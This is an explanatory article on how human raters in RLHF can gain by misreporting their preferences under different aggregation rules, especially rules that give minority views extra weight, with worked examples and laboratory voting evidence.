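# Strategic misreporting when preference learning protects minority views

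## How are raters' judgments combined, and what counts as misreporting?

Strategic misreporting in preference learning means giving false judgments to an AI system's training process to change what the system learns. Companies that build language models pay raters to judge the models' answers, then train the models to produce more of what the raters favour. Raters disagree, often because their values differ, so every training method includes a procedure for combining their judgments into one result. Some procedures follow the majority, while others give extra weight to people the majority would otherwise outvote. A rater who knows the procedure and cares about the result may be able to move it further in their favour with a false judgment than with a true one.

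Raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, are the people who supply the judgments. An aggregation rule is the procedure that combines their reports.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The dominant training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model that has learned to continue text from a large body of human writing, including harmful and biased writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the rest into four steps. First, raters rank some of the model's outputs. Where several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their judgments. They then fit a reward model, a function that scores any output by how much raters would like it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

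In the usual form of the task a rater sees one prompt and two outputs, A and B, and picks the better. Developers assume that a hidden score r lies behind the pick, and that the gap between the two scores governs how often the better output wins. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, makes the assumption exact:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

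Equal scores give each output an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chances.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all recorded comparisons. Each term is the loss for one comparison. A comparison that the reward model gets right by 4 points adds about 0.02, and one that it gets wrong by 4 points adds about 4.

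The last step produces the policy, which is the trained model's rule for choosing outputs, possibly at random. Developers train it to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In the ideal case, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the output's reward and β sets how strongly training favours reward (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). With β at 10, a lead of half a point in reward multiplies an output's odds against its rival by about 148, so a small difference in reward can make the policy almost certain to choose one output over the other. Direct preference optimisation, a popular variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

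Standard RLHF pools comparisons without regard to who made them. This does little harm if raters differ only through random error, but if they differ in what they value, the fitted scores are a compromise. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for every output, the reward model ranks outputs exactly as the Borda count would. This voting rule scores an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so it favors outputs that most people find tolerable over outputs that some love and others hate. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, which leads instead to the Copeland rule, where an option's rank depends on how many head-to-head majority contests it wins.

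These choices change the model, even though they look like data cleaning. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five treatments of disagreement among raters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when training kept every rating, 0.229 when it used averages, 0.158 when it used a majority vote, 0.146 when it used one rating picked at random, and 0.039 when it kept only the cases of full consensus. Toxicity is only one measure, and a less toxic model does not necessarily serve minorities better.

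*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on minorities. It fitted one reward model to the pooled choices of two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 played the part of the raters, so the results are evidence about the effects of pooling more than about how people behave.

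### One disagreement, three answers

Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religious festival. Output A is a sharp joke and output B a mild one. Two raters find the sharp one much funnier; the third celebrates the festival and dislikes it. Their utilities, on a common scale from 0 to 10, are these:

| | Output A (sharp) | Output B (mild) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Rater 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 4 |
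| Mean | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Lowest | 1 | 4 |

Average welfare is the mean of all raters' utilities from a policy, and a rule that maximises it selects A. Rater 3 loses 3 points when A is chosen over B, but the other two gain 8 between them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) aim to maximise average welfare in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assuming that the raters represent the population the model should serve.

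A maximin rule maximises the utility of the worst-off rater, and it selects B. Mixing the two outputs would not raise that utility, because rater 3 is worst off under every mixture and prefers B.

A proportional rule gives each group influence in line with its share of participants. Two raters in three favour A, so the policy produces A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Rater 3's expected utility is then 2, and the mean is 5.8. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, state the requirement as a floor: the probability of each group's favourite output must be at least some fraction α of the group's share, and α = 1 means exact proportionality. Random dictatorship, a rule that draws one participant at random and follows that participant's preference, meets the floor at α = 1. They argue for proportionality using a near-tie in which slightly more than half the raters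 prefer A. Standard RLHF without a drift penalty then yields a policy that always produces A, and a tiny shift in opinion flips it to always producing B.

The three rules require different information. To apply the proportional rule to this table, a developer only needs to know which output each rater prefers. Average welfare also depends on how strong each rater's preference is. Maximin depends on how well off each rater is relative to the others. A developer cannot learn this from raters' choices between outputs, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the differences between a rater's scores. Any method that compares levels across people therefore has to set a common zero by convention.

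### Giving a minority more than its numbers

The simplest method is to decide the weights in advance. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for classifiers. The designer allots seats on an imaginary jury to raters with specified characteristics, and could give a third of the seats to a group that makes up a twentieth of the raters. The system repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, predicts each juror's vote using a model of that rater, and reports a combined verdict.

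Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a fixed weight at an earlier stage, when choosing which data to collect. In their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), an AI model predicts most people's preferences from their profiles, and a limited budget pays for real answers to some of the comparisons. Each member of a designated group has γ times the weight of each person outside it in deciding where the budget goes. In the main experiments, the group was 10% of the population and γ was 2, so the group had about 18% of the total weight.

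Another approach lets the weight grow with dissent. No well-known training method gives an individual rater more votes just for disagreeing, but two come close. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that keeps a running weight for each group. Whenever training draws a comparison from a group, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by an amount that rises with the loss on the comparison, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. A group whose choices the model keeps getting wrong therefore gains weight and has more influence on later updates.

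WAPA combines its fixed weight with a dynamic one of this kind. Each person has a score U, at most 1, for how accurately the training data currently represent their preferences. The method multiplies the value of any improvement for that person by (U + ε) raised to the power ρ − 1. At the settings in the main experiments (ε = 0.5, ρ = −5), someone with a score of 0.7 gets about 2.5 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.9. A person's priority falls as the data about them improve. With human answers for 20% of comparisons, the combined weights recovered 75–86% of the average gap in predictive performance between training on AI guesses alone and training on the true labels.

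The group weights of Ramesh and colleagues depend on the choices that group members report, so misreporting can change them. WAPA instead estimates U from the predictions of several AI models before anyone answers, so within a round of collection a person could get a larger weight only through the profile, not by answering oddly.

Giving dissenters more weight assumes that people whose judgments are badly predicted are being neglected. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) instead lowers the weight of a minority group's label the more strongly a global reward model disagrees with it, on the grounds that a very large disagreement is more likely to be a mistake. Which approach is better depends on how much of the extreme dissent in a dataset is error, which varies between datasets.

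MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) instead favours the worst-off group. It does not require the groups to be specified beforehand. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best explains that rater's choices, refits each model on its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest utility and updating the policy in that group's favour.

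In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced reviews that were positive and long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A test with a larger model, Tulu2-7B, measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the untuned original. On one dataset, a single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mix won 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's, while MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%. The majority lost nothing there, partly because the two groups' preferences were compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. No such compromise is possible with the joke about the festival. The experiments also assumed that every rater reported sincerely, and Kleine Buening and colleagues later proved that MaxMin-RLHF can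 reward insincere reports.

Dissent weights and worst-off rules overlap in practice. Ramesh and colleagues use group weights that rise to minimise the loss of the worst-served group, whereas a fixed weight stays at the value the designer chose. As ρ becomes very negative, WAPA's allocation converges on the one that does most for the worst-represented person.

### Telling a misreport from other false labels

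A rater misreports when they report something other than their true preference in order to change the outcome. Both parts of this definition exclude reports that look like misreports in a dataset.

Honest disagreement is not misreporting, but what counts as an honest answer depends on what raters are asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. A rater may extend the developers' own judgment to cases they have no time for. In that role, a rater who marks down an output that company policy allows has answered wrongly, even if sincerely. A rater may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or raters may have authority as a representative sample of the public, so that their preferences count because of who holds them. Protecting minority views makes most sense in the authority role, or when raters serve as an opinion poll, because developers are then asking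 for each rater's own preference. Even then, two raters may disagree only because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

Careless answers fail the second half of the definition because they have no aim. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports an experiment in which raters' stated preferences were secretly swapped, and the raters did not notice 91% of the swaps. Such errors need not cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that leaned in a particular direction, so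 a skewed result is weak evidence that anyone skewed it on purpose.

Sabotage and strategic misreporting are both deliberate, but they have different motives. A strategic rater wants a policy they like, and will tell the truth whenever that serves this goal best. A saboteur wants to damage the model and will lie under any aggregation rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore distinguish their problem from research on adversarial corruption, in which an attacker controls some fraction of the data. Changing the aggregation rule can make a strategic rater honest, but protecting a model from saboteurs requires methods that still work when some of the data is bad.

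### What a rater can misstate

A rater can misstate the direction of a preference, calling B better when they prefer A. This rarely helps the rater when there are only two outputs, but it can when there are three. A rater who likes A best and sees B as its main rival can rank B below a third output that they like less than B. Under a Borda-like rule, that report lowers B's score.

Raters can misreport how strong their preferences are wherever the rule for combining judgments takes strength into account. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, raters chose among grades running from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction. The dataset keeps only the three annotations per task that agreed most closely, which reduces the influence of a lone exaggerator but also of a lone honest dissenter. In *CoVal* (2026), a study for OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues asked about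 1,000 people to rate criteria for good answers from −10 to 10, where the sign gave the direction and the size showed how much they cared. One of the study's scores weights each criterion by its mean rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated at 10 therefore counts as much as one that sixteen people rated at an average of 5. Participants in a research study had little reason to inflate their ratings, but they would have one if the same score steered a product they used.

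Simple choices between two options also show how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater with a true gap of 1 in favor of A would pick A in about 73 of 100 similar comparisons. If that rater picks A all 100 times, they imitate someone with a far larger gap. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a misreporting rater as one who answers throughout as a person with different preferences would. Exaggeration means overstating how strong or extreme a preference is, while free riding means hiding a liking for an option that will probably win anyway, so that the rule treats the rater as neglected.

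Group membership is the third thing raters can misreport, and they have a reason to do so when a known group gets a fixed weight. *Lie for a Dime* (2017) found across four studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, that many participants misrepresented characteristics such as their demographics to qualify for a study. They lied to get into paid studies and had no policy to influence, so the finding shows only how easily such claims go unchecked. Where an algorithm infers the groups from choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, a rater can change group by answering differently.

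### Strategyproofness

A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write f for the aggregation rule, uᵢ for rater i's utility from the resulting policy, tᵢ for that rater's true preference, s for any other report, and R for everyone else's reports. The rule is strategyproof if, for every rater and every choice of tᵢ, s and R,

uᵢ(f(tᵢ, R)) ≥ uᵢ(f(s, R))

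When labels are noisy or the policy is random, uᵢ is expected utility, as in the definitions of both Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Regret is the most that a rater could gain by misreporting, a term used in the work on machine-learned auctions that An and Du (2026) review in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. A strategyproof rule keeps regret at zero for everyone, and an approximately strategyproof rule keeps it below a stated small amount.

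Maximising average welfare fails the test, even though it weights all raters equally. If rater 3 in the joke example reports utilities of 0 for A and 9 for B instead of the true 1 and 4, the reported totals become 18 for A and 19 for B, and the rule switches to B. Rater 3's true utility rises from 1 to 4, while the true mean falls from 6.3 to 4.7. But passing the test is not enough to recommend a rule, since a rule that produces B whatever anyone reports would pass, and so would one that always follows rater 1's report.

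## Why can extra weight for minority views reward exaggeration?

When rater 3 lied about the festival joke, the false numbers changed the reported totals, but rater 3 still counted as one rater among three. Under a rule that gives dissenters extra weight, an exaggerated report changes the rater's stated position and also increases the weight given to that position.

### Dissent weights in a five-rater example

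An invented example gives a sense of the size of the effect. Five raters decide how cautious a model should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four of them want 0.4 and one wants 0.7, and each rater prefers a result closer to their own ideal. The developers take a weighted average of the reports. To protect dissenters, they give each report a weight of

1 + 5 × (its distance from the median report)

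The median is the middle of the five sorted reports, which is 0.4. If everyone is honest, each majority rater has a weight of 1 and the dissenter has a weight of 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. The result is (4 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.7) / 6.5, or 0.515. If the dissenter instead reports 1.0, their weight rises to 4 and the result is (4 × 0.4 + 4 × 1.0) / 8 = 0.70, which is the result they want.

The same lie has less effect under simpler rules:

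| Rule | Everyone honest | Dissenter reports 1.0 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Dissenter's weight fixed at 2.5 | 0.515 | 0.631 | 0.12 |
| Weight grows with dissent | 0.515 | 0.70 | 0.18 |

Exaggeration helps the person doing it under all three rules, since even with equal weights it brings the result closer to their honest report of 0.7. A fixed extra weight roughly doubles the shift, and a weight that grows with dissent roughly triples it. With the growing weight, exaggeration also becomes more effective as the report gets more extreme. An extra 0.01 moves the result by about 0.005 near 0.7 and by about 0.007 near 1.0. With equal weights, it always moves the result by 0.002.

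Majority raters can exploit the formula too. Suppose the dissenter honestly reports 0.7, and one of the four majority raters reports 0.1 instead of 0.4. Both reports are 0.3 from the median, so each gets a weight of 2.5. The result is (2.5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 0.7) / 8 = 0.40. All four majority raters get the result they want, and the dissenter is worse off than under equal weights. The false report cancels the protection because the formula depends only on distance from the median, so it gives a feigned dissenter as much weight as a real one.

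If both sides exaggerate, much of the effect cancels out. If the dissenter reports 1.0 and one majority rater reports 0, the result is 0.52, close to what honest reports would produce. A second majority report of 0 lowers the result to 0.40. But a third would backfire, because the median would fall to 0, increasing the dissenter's weight to 6 and raising the result to 0.60. Even when the exaggerations cancel out, they make the record misleading. Someone reading the reports 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 would think the group was deeply divided, although four of its five members agree completely.

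To gain from exaggerating, the dissenter also has to know roughly how the rule works and what the others will say. Had the other four wanted 0.65, a report of 1.0 would have produced 0.79, which is further from 0.7 than the honest result of 0.66. An and Du describe annotators as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule". They list protecting minority values without enabling "targeted manipulation of subgroup models" as an open problem.

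The formula is a crude simplification, but its central feature also appears in Ramesh and colleagues' method, where a group's reported choices affect its weight. Suppose the model scores output B 2 points above output A, while members of some group like A enough to pick it 70% of the time. Their average loss per comparison is then about 1.53. If they all pick A every time, it rises to about 2.13, and the group's weight grows faster. In a large group, though, many members must exaggerate to have much effect. One member barely changes the group's average loss, so a lone exaggerator gains much less than in the five-rater example.

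### Looking like the worst-off rater

A maximin rule has no weighting formula, but it gives a decisive say to whoever appears worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF rewards misreporting, using only two raters and two outputs. Each output has two features, say detail and warmth. Output a has 1/2 of each, and output b has 3/4 of detail and no warmth. A rater's parameters are the values they place on each feature, and their return from an output is the sum of each feature's amount times its value.

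Rater 1 has parameters (1, 0) and so cares only about detail. Rater 2 has parameters (1/2, 1/2) and cares equally about both.

| | Return from a | Return from b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true parameters (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2, true parameters (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1, false report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the lowest return is 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b, so the rule picks a. Rater 1 then reports (1, −1), claiming to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. Rater 1's reported return under a falls to 0, which is now the lowest under a, while the lowest under b is still 3/8, so the rule switches to b. Rater 1's true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Rater 1's exaggeration has therefore reduced the lowest true return, which the rule is meant to raise.

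The proof assumes enough data to learn each report exactly, ignores the penalty for drifting from the original model, and has the policy pick a single output. Mixing outputs at random would weaken the result. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), the best mixture for the apparently worst-off rater produces output a three times in seven and output b four times in seven, which gives rater 1 a true return of about 0.64. But rater 1 can raise that return to about 0.71 by reporting (1, −4), and larger exaggerations bring it closer to 3/4.

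Rater 1 can also gain without inventing a dislike. If they report (1/2, 0), halving the value they place on detail, their apparent returns are 1/4 from a and 3/8 from b. They then look worst off under a, so the rule picks b. Reporting (3, 0), triple their true value, would not help, because rater 1 would look very well off under both outputs and the rule would still protect rater 2. Under a maximin rule, a rater can therefore gain by understating how much they benefit. This depends on where zero lies on each rater's scale. The example sets it by treating an output with neither feature as worth nothing to anyone.

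### Ordinary aggregation is manipulable too

As the joke example showed, rules that give minorities no special protection can also reward lies. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two outputs to show this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each rater's rewards separately and maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. Rater 1 again has parameters (1, 0), but rater 2 now has (0, 1) and cares only about warmth. Honest reports give totals of 1 for output a and 3/4 for output b, so the method picks a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1) instead, a's total drops to 1/2 and the method picks b. Rater 1 gains 1/4, the same as under MaxMin-RLHF, and rater 2's reward falls from 1/2 to 0.

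Here the effects of inflating and shrinking a report are reversed. Tripling the report to (3, 0) gives totals of 2 for a and 2.25 for b, so rater 1 wins by overstating how much they like detail. Halving the original report would only reduce their influence. Protecting the worst-off rater therefore changes which lies work, but an unprotected average is no safer in this example.

A second construction in the same paper shows how much one rater can reduce average welfare. For example, suppose there are eleven raters. Ten of them value one feature at 1 each, and output a has almost a full unit of it, so a is worth about 10 points in total. Rater 1 gets nothing from a and only 0.01 from output b. Output b also has almost a full unit of a third feature that no rater values. Rater 1 reports caring only about this third feature, at a strength of 10, the most the scale allows. The total reported value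 of b is then slightly higher than that of a, so the method picks b. Rater 1 gains 0.01 points, while the other ten lose almost a full point each. Average welfare falls from about 0.91 to about 0.001.

This is a worst case, and it depends on the ten honest raters holding preferences at only a tenth of the permitted strength, which lets one person who exaggerates outweigh them all. If all ten cared at full strength, output a would be worth about 100 points, and the same lie would fail. A tighter cap on reported strength would protect them, but it would also understate the preferences of any rater who really does care ten times more than other people.

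### Why standard RLHF is a Borda count, and how to exploit it

Standard RLHF can still reward exaggeration even though it doesn't ask raters how much they care, because its reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the share of comparisons that each one wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces this ranking to how the reward model is fitted. Apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large, training stops when each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so when developers draw the pairs for comparison uniformly at random, an output that won more often must end up with a higher score.

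Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that RLHF inherits this weakness. Suppose five raters compare every pair among four outputs, W, X, Y and Z. Three raters rank them W, X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them X, W, Y, Z. W wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and X wins 12, so W gets the highest score. If one of the two X supporters falsely claims that Y and Z are both better than W, W drops to 11 wins while X stays at 12, so X gets the highest score instead.

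This rater had already given X all the direct help they could by honestly preferring it to W. The only other way to help X was to hurt W by falsely reporting that they preferred outputs nobody wanted. The lie carries little risk here, since Y ends up with only 6 wins and Z with 1. But any of the three W supporters could retaliate by lying about X in the same way.

Both lies change the order of the outputs. Strength of preference matters less, because the Borda count depends on an output's place in each rater's own ranking. If a rater always picks the output they prefer, liking one enormously gives it no more wins than liking it slightly more than the next best. This gives some protection against exaggeration, but it can hurt minorities with a great deal at stake.

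Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a lot.

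Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point each when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10 each. The average user gains 1.2 points, so a rule that counted the strength of preferences would have the chatbot mention it. But the rule would do the same whenever the minority reported a gain above 4. If their true gain were only 2, the average user would lose 0.4 points, yet the minority could still get the grant mentioned by reporting 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues argue that a method sensitive to strength might serve low-income students better, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

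They also prove that however many comparisons a developer collects, some combinations of hidden preferences will make the learned ranking differ from the ranking by average utility. To account reliably for how strongly people hold their preferences, a developer needs more than a record of which option each person chose. Ratings could supply that information, but raters can inflate them.

Noisy choices reveal some information about the strength of a preference, though, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is enough to reward exaggeration in ordinary RLHF. In their model, raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the trained model affects everyone's welfare as if it answered each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked rater. Suppose one of 100 raters has a true gap of 1 in favour of an answer and would honestly choose it 73% of the time. By choosing as if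 the gap were 4, they pick it 98% of the time and raise the model's chance of giving it by about a quarter of a percentage point. The gain is tiny, but a stronger report always does slightly better, so there is no best report.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the incentive disappears if raters are perfectly consistent. Someone who already picks their preferred answer every time cannot pick it more often, and picking the other one would only hurt them. Consistent raters did gain by lying in the Borda example because the developers there train the model to produce only the top-scoring output, so a false vote for Y over W doesn't hurt the liar. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system may later have to choose between Y and W, and the false vote makes it more likely to choose the one the rater likes less.

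### Welfare floors and effective weights

A developer can also protect a minority by guaranteeing each rater a minimum level of welfare. In the version that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, the developer maximises a weighted total of all raters' welfare while keeping each rater at or above their minimum. They measure welfare relative to a model that chooses between answers at random, so zero means that the trained model is no better or worse for that rater than the random one.

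They prove that floors work like extra weight. If wₙ is rater n's ordinary weight and Uₙ is their welfare, the best policy with floors also maximises

the sum over all raters of (wₙ + ηₙ) × Uₙ

Here ηₙ is never negative, and it is positive only for raters whose floor binds, meaning that they would drop below it without protection. Raising such a rater's floor by a small amount reduces the best attainable total by ηₙ times that amount.

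Suppose a model answers questions about drugs and questions about diet, and can answer either kind bluntly or gently. Four raters want blunt answers about drugs and don't care about diet. Each of them gets 1/2 if the drug answers are always blunt, −1/2 if they are always gentle, and 0 if the model flips a coin. A fifth rater dislikes blunt drug answers twice as strongly as each of the others likes them, and likes blunt diet answers with a strength of 1. Each rater has a weight of 1.

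Without floors, the model is always blunt about both drugs and diet. The majority raters get 1/2 each, and the fifth gets −1/2, made up of −1 from the drug answers and 1/2 from the diet answers. With a floor of zero for everyone, the model gives blunt drug answers only 75% of the time, so the fifth rater gets exactly 0 and the majority raters get 1/4 each. The fifth rater's η is 1, which raises their effective weight from 1 to 2. At that weight, their preference against blunt drug answers exactly offsets the other four raters' combined preference for them, so the best policy can be to give blunt drug answers some of the time rather than always or never.

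The theorem takes the reports as given, so any claim about which lies would benefit a rater is an inference from the formula. Suppose first that the fifth rater in the example multiplies everything they report by 1.5. The floor requires their reported welfare to be at least zero, and multiplying a number by 1.5 doesn't change whether it is above or below zero, so the drug answers stay blunt 75% of the time. Because the reported numbers are larger, less extra weight is enough to reach the floor. η falls from 1 to 1/3, and the rater ends up with the same influence as before.

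To gain from a floor of zero by lying, a rater must therefore change the direction of their report, meaning the balance between the things they like and dislike. Suppose the fifth rater honestly reports the objection to blunt drug answers but says that they value blunt diet answers at 0.2 instead of 1. The diet answers then seem to make up for much less of the harm, so the developer has to cut blunt drug answers to 55% to keep the reported welfare at zero. The diet answers stay blunt, and the rater's true welfare rises from 0 to 0.4. The rater gains by hiding that they like something they were going to get anyway, much as free riders do in elections. Overstating only the objection would also work. If the rater reported its strength as 3 instead of 2, blunt drug answers would fall to about 67% and the rater's true welfare would rise to about 0.17.

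A zero floor doesn't stop raters from gaining by inflating their whole report, because the developer still maximises the weighted total above the floors. If the fifth rater triples everything, their reported objection to blunt drug answers outweighs the wishes of the other four. The majority raters' own floors limit gentle answers about drugs to 50%; without those floors, the model would always be gentle about drugs. The fifth rater's true welfare still rises to 1/2.

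Under other floors, different lies benefit a rater. If the developer allows each rater a fixed loss of up to 1/4, a rater can tighten their protection by inflating their report, because a true loss of 1/4 then looks larger than the allowance. Letting each rater lose a set percentage of the most they could gain avoids this, since the allowance grows with the report. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider setting everyone's floor at the highest minimum that all raters can reach together. As in the maximin example, a rater then gains by appearing to benefit less.

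Binding floors can give a few people a great deal of influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors using the estimated preferences of 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Some of them did worse than a coin flip under average welfare and under ordinary RLHF. Floors removed losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a small number of people whose floors were binding. Leaving out one of these people raised everyone else's welfare. A binding floor is therefore worth far more to a rater than an ordinary share in the average, which raises the potential reward for a false report that triggers one.

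## Do people exaggerate when the rule rewards it?

The arguments so far assume that raters notice when misreporting would benefit them, and then do it. Voting experiments can test that assumption. In the usual design, researchers assign each participant an ideal result and pay them more the closer the group's result is to it. Because the researchers know everyone's true preference, they can see who misreports and by how much.

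### Averages and medians in the laboratory

Three experiments compared a rule that averages all votes with one that takes the median. Under averaging, someone who wants a higher result than the group would otherwise reach can bring the result closer to their ideal by voting above it. When the rule takes the median of votes on a single scale, moving a vote further from the middle on the same side doesn't change the result, so exaggerating doesn't help.

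Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide 100 units of money among three public projects. A participant could earn €2 in a round, but €1.05 if the result was just 4 units from their ideal. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had groups of 21 vote for a number from 0 to 20. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, used groups of five and a scale from 1 to 100, and let participants watch one another's votes and change their own until time ran out. In the table, an honest vote exactly matches the participant's assigned ideal.

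| | Participants | Average pay | Votes under averaging | Votes under the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppe and Rollmann | 120 | €13.98 | 6% honest | 19% honest |
| De Sinopoli and colleagues | 252 | €13 (averaging groups) | 9% honest | 20% honest |
| Louis and colleagues | 135 | €15.10 | 20.3 points from ideal | 12.5 points from ideal |

Few people voted honestly under averaging, but not every false vote was a calculated exaggeration. In the groups of 21, 44% of votes were exactly at the end of the scale nearest the voter's ideal, which was the most profitable vote for nearly everyone. Almost half were neither honest nor fully extreme. In the budget experiment, 36% of votes exactly matched the theoretical equilibrium, which usually meant giving the whole budget to one project, and 49% came within 10% of it. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*,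 had earlier studied averaged votes on the quantity of a single public good, and Puppe and Rollmann describe their findings as consistent with that study.

Participants exaggerated even when they had little to gain. In a group of 21, someone whose ideal is 5 can vote 0 and lower the average by 5/21, or about 0.24. This gains them about a quarter of a point in a round with a maximum of 20. But the lie takes almost no effort, since the voter only has to know which side of the likely result their ideal is on.

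People also learned to exaggerate. When participants in the budget experiment didn't know one another's ideals, honest votes under averaging fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. De Sinopoli and colleagues separated the effect of feedback from that of practice. For the first five rounds they didn't announce results, and only about a quarter of votes went to the extreme, a share that didn't rise over those rounds. They then announced the result after each round and let everyone keep the same ideal for five rounds. Among participants who didn't know how the others' ideals were spread, extreme votes rose from 30% in the first two of those rounds to 51% in the last two. The share dropped when these participants received new ideals, so part of what they had learned was specific to their previous ideal.

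People with ideals near the ends of the scale voted for the extreme more often than people near the centre, by 58% to 23%. But they also had less far to move. Someone whose ideal is 2 only has to move their vote by 2 to reach the end, while someone at 9 has to move it by 9. The higher percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people with unusual views are more inclined to exaggerate. Louis and colleagues instead measured how far people's votes were from their ideals. Under averaging, the distance was 18.7 points on average for the two outermost members of each group, slightly less than the 22.5 points for the members between them and the middle voter.

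### Why the median did not make people honest

Four votes in five were false even under the median rule. This need not count against the theory, because most of these votes made no difference to the result, so the voters had no reason to be careful with them. In the budget experiment, 60% of votes under the median rule served the voter as well as any other vote, assuming everyone else was honest. Some participants said afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. People whose vote could decide the result took more care. When everyone knew everyone's ideals, 42% of their votes were honest, compared with 19% for the rest. In the experiment by Louis and colleagues, the middle member of each group voted only 2.8 points from their ideal.

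The median therefore protected the result better than it protected the individual reports. Louis and colleagues found that results under averaging were 8.5 points away from what honest votes would have produced, compared with 2.3 points under the median. They had chosen groups in which the rules should lead to different results, so the gap would probably be smaller in a random group. This may be enough for a developer who only needs a good overall result, but one who also uses the individual reports, for instance to find out which groups disagree, would still have a lot of false data.

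Dropping the most extreme votes before averaging reduced exaggeration much less than switching to the median did. A third of the participants in the same experiment used a rule that discarded the highest and lowest of the five votes and averaged the other three. They still voted 19.5 points from their ideals, not significantly different from the 20.3 points under plain averaging. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the published version of the study, concludes that people keep exaggerating at all but the most extreme levels of trimming.

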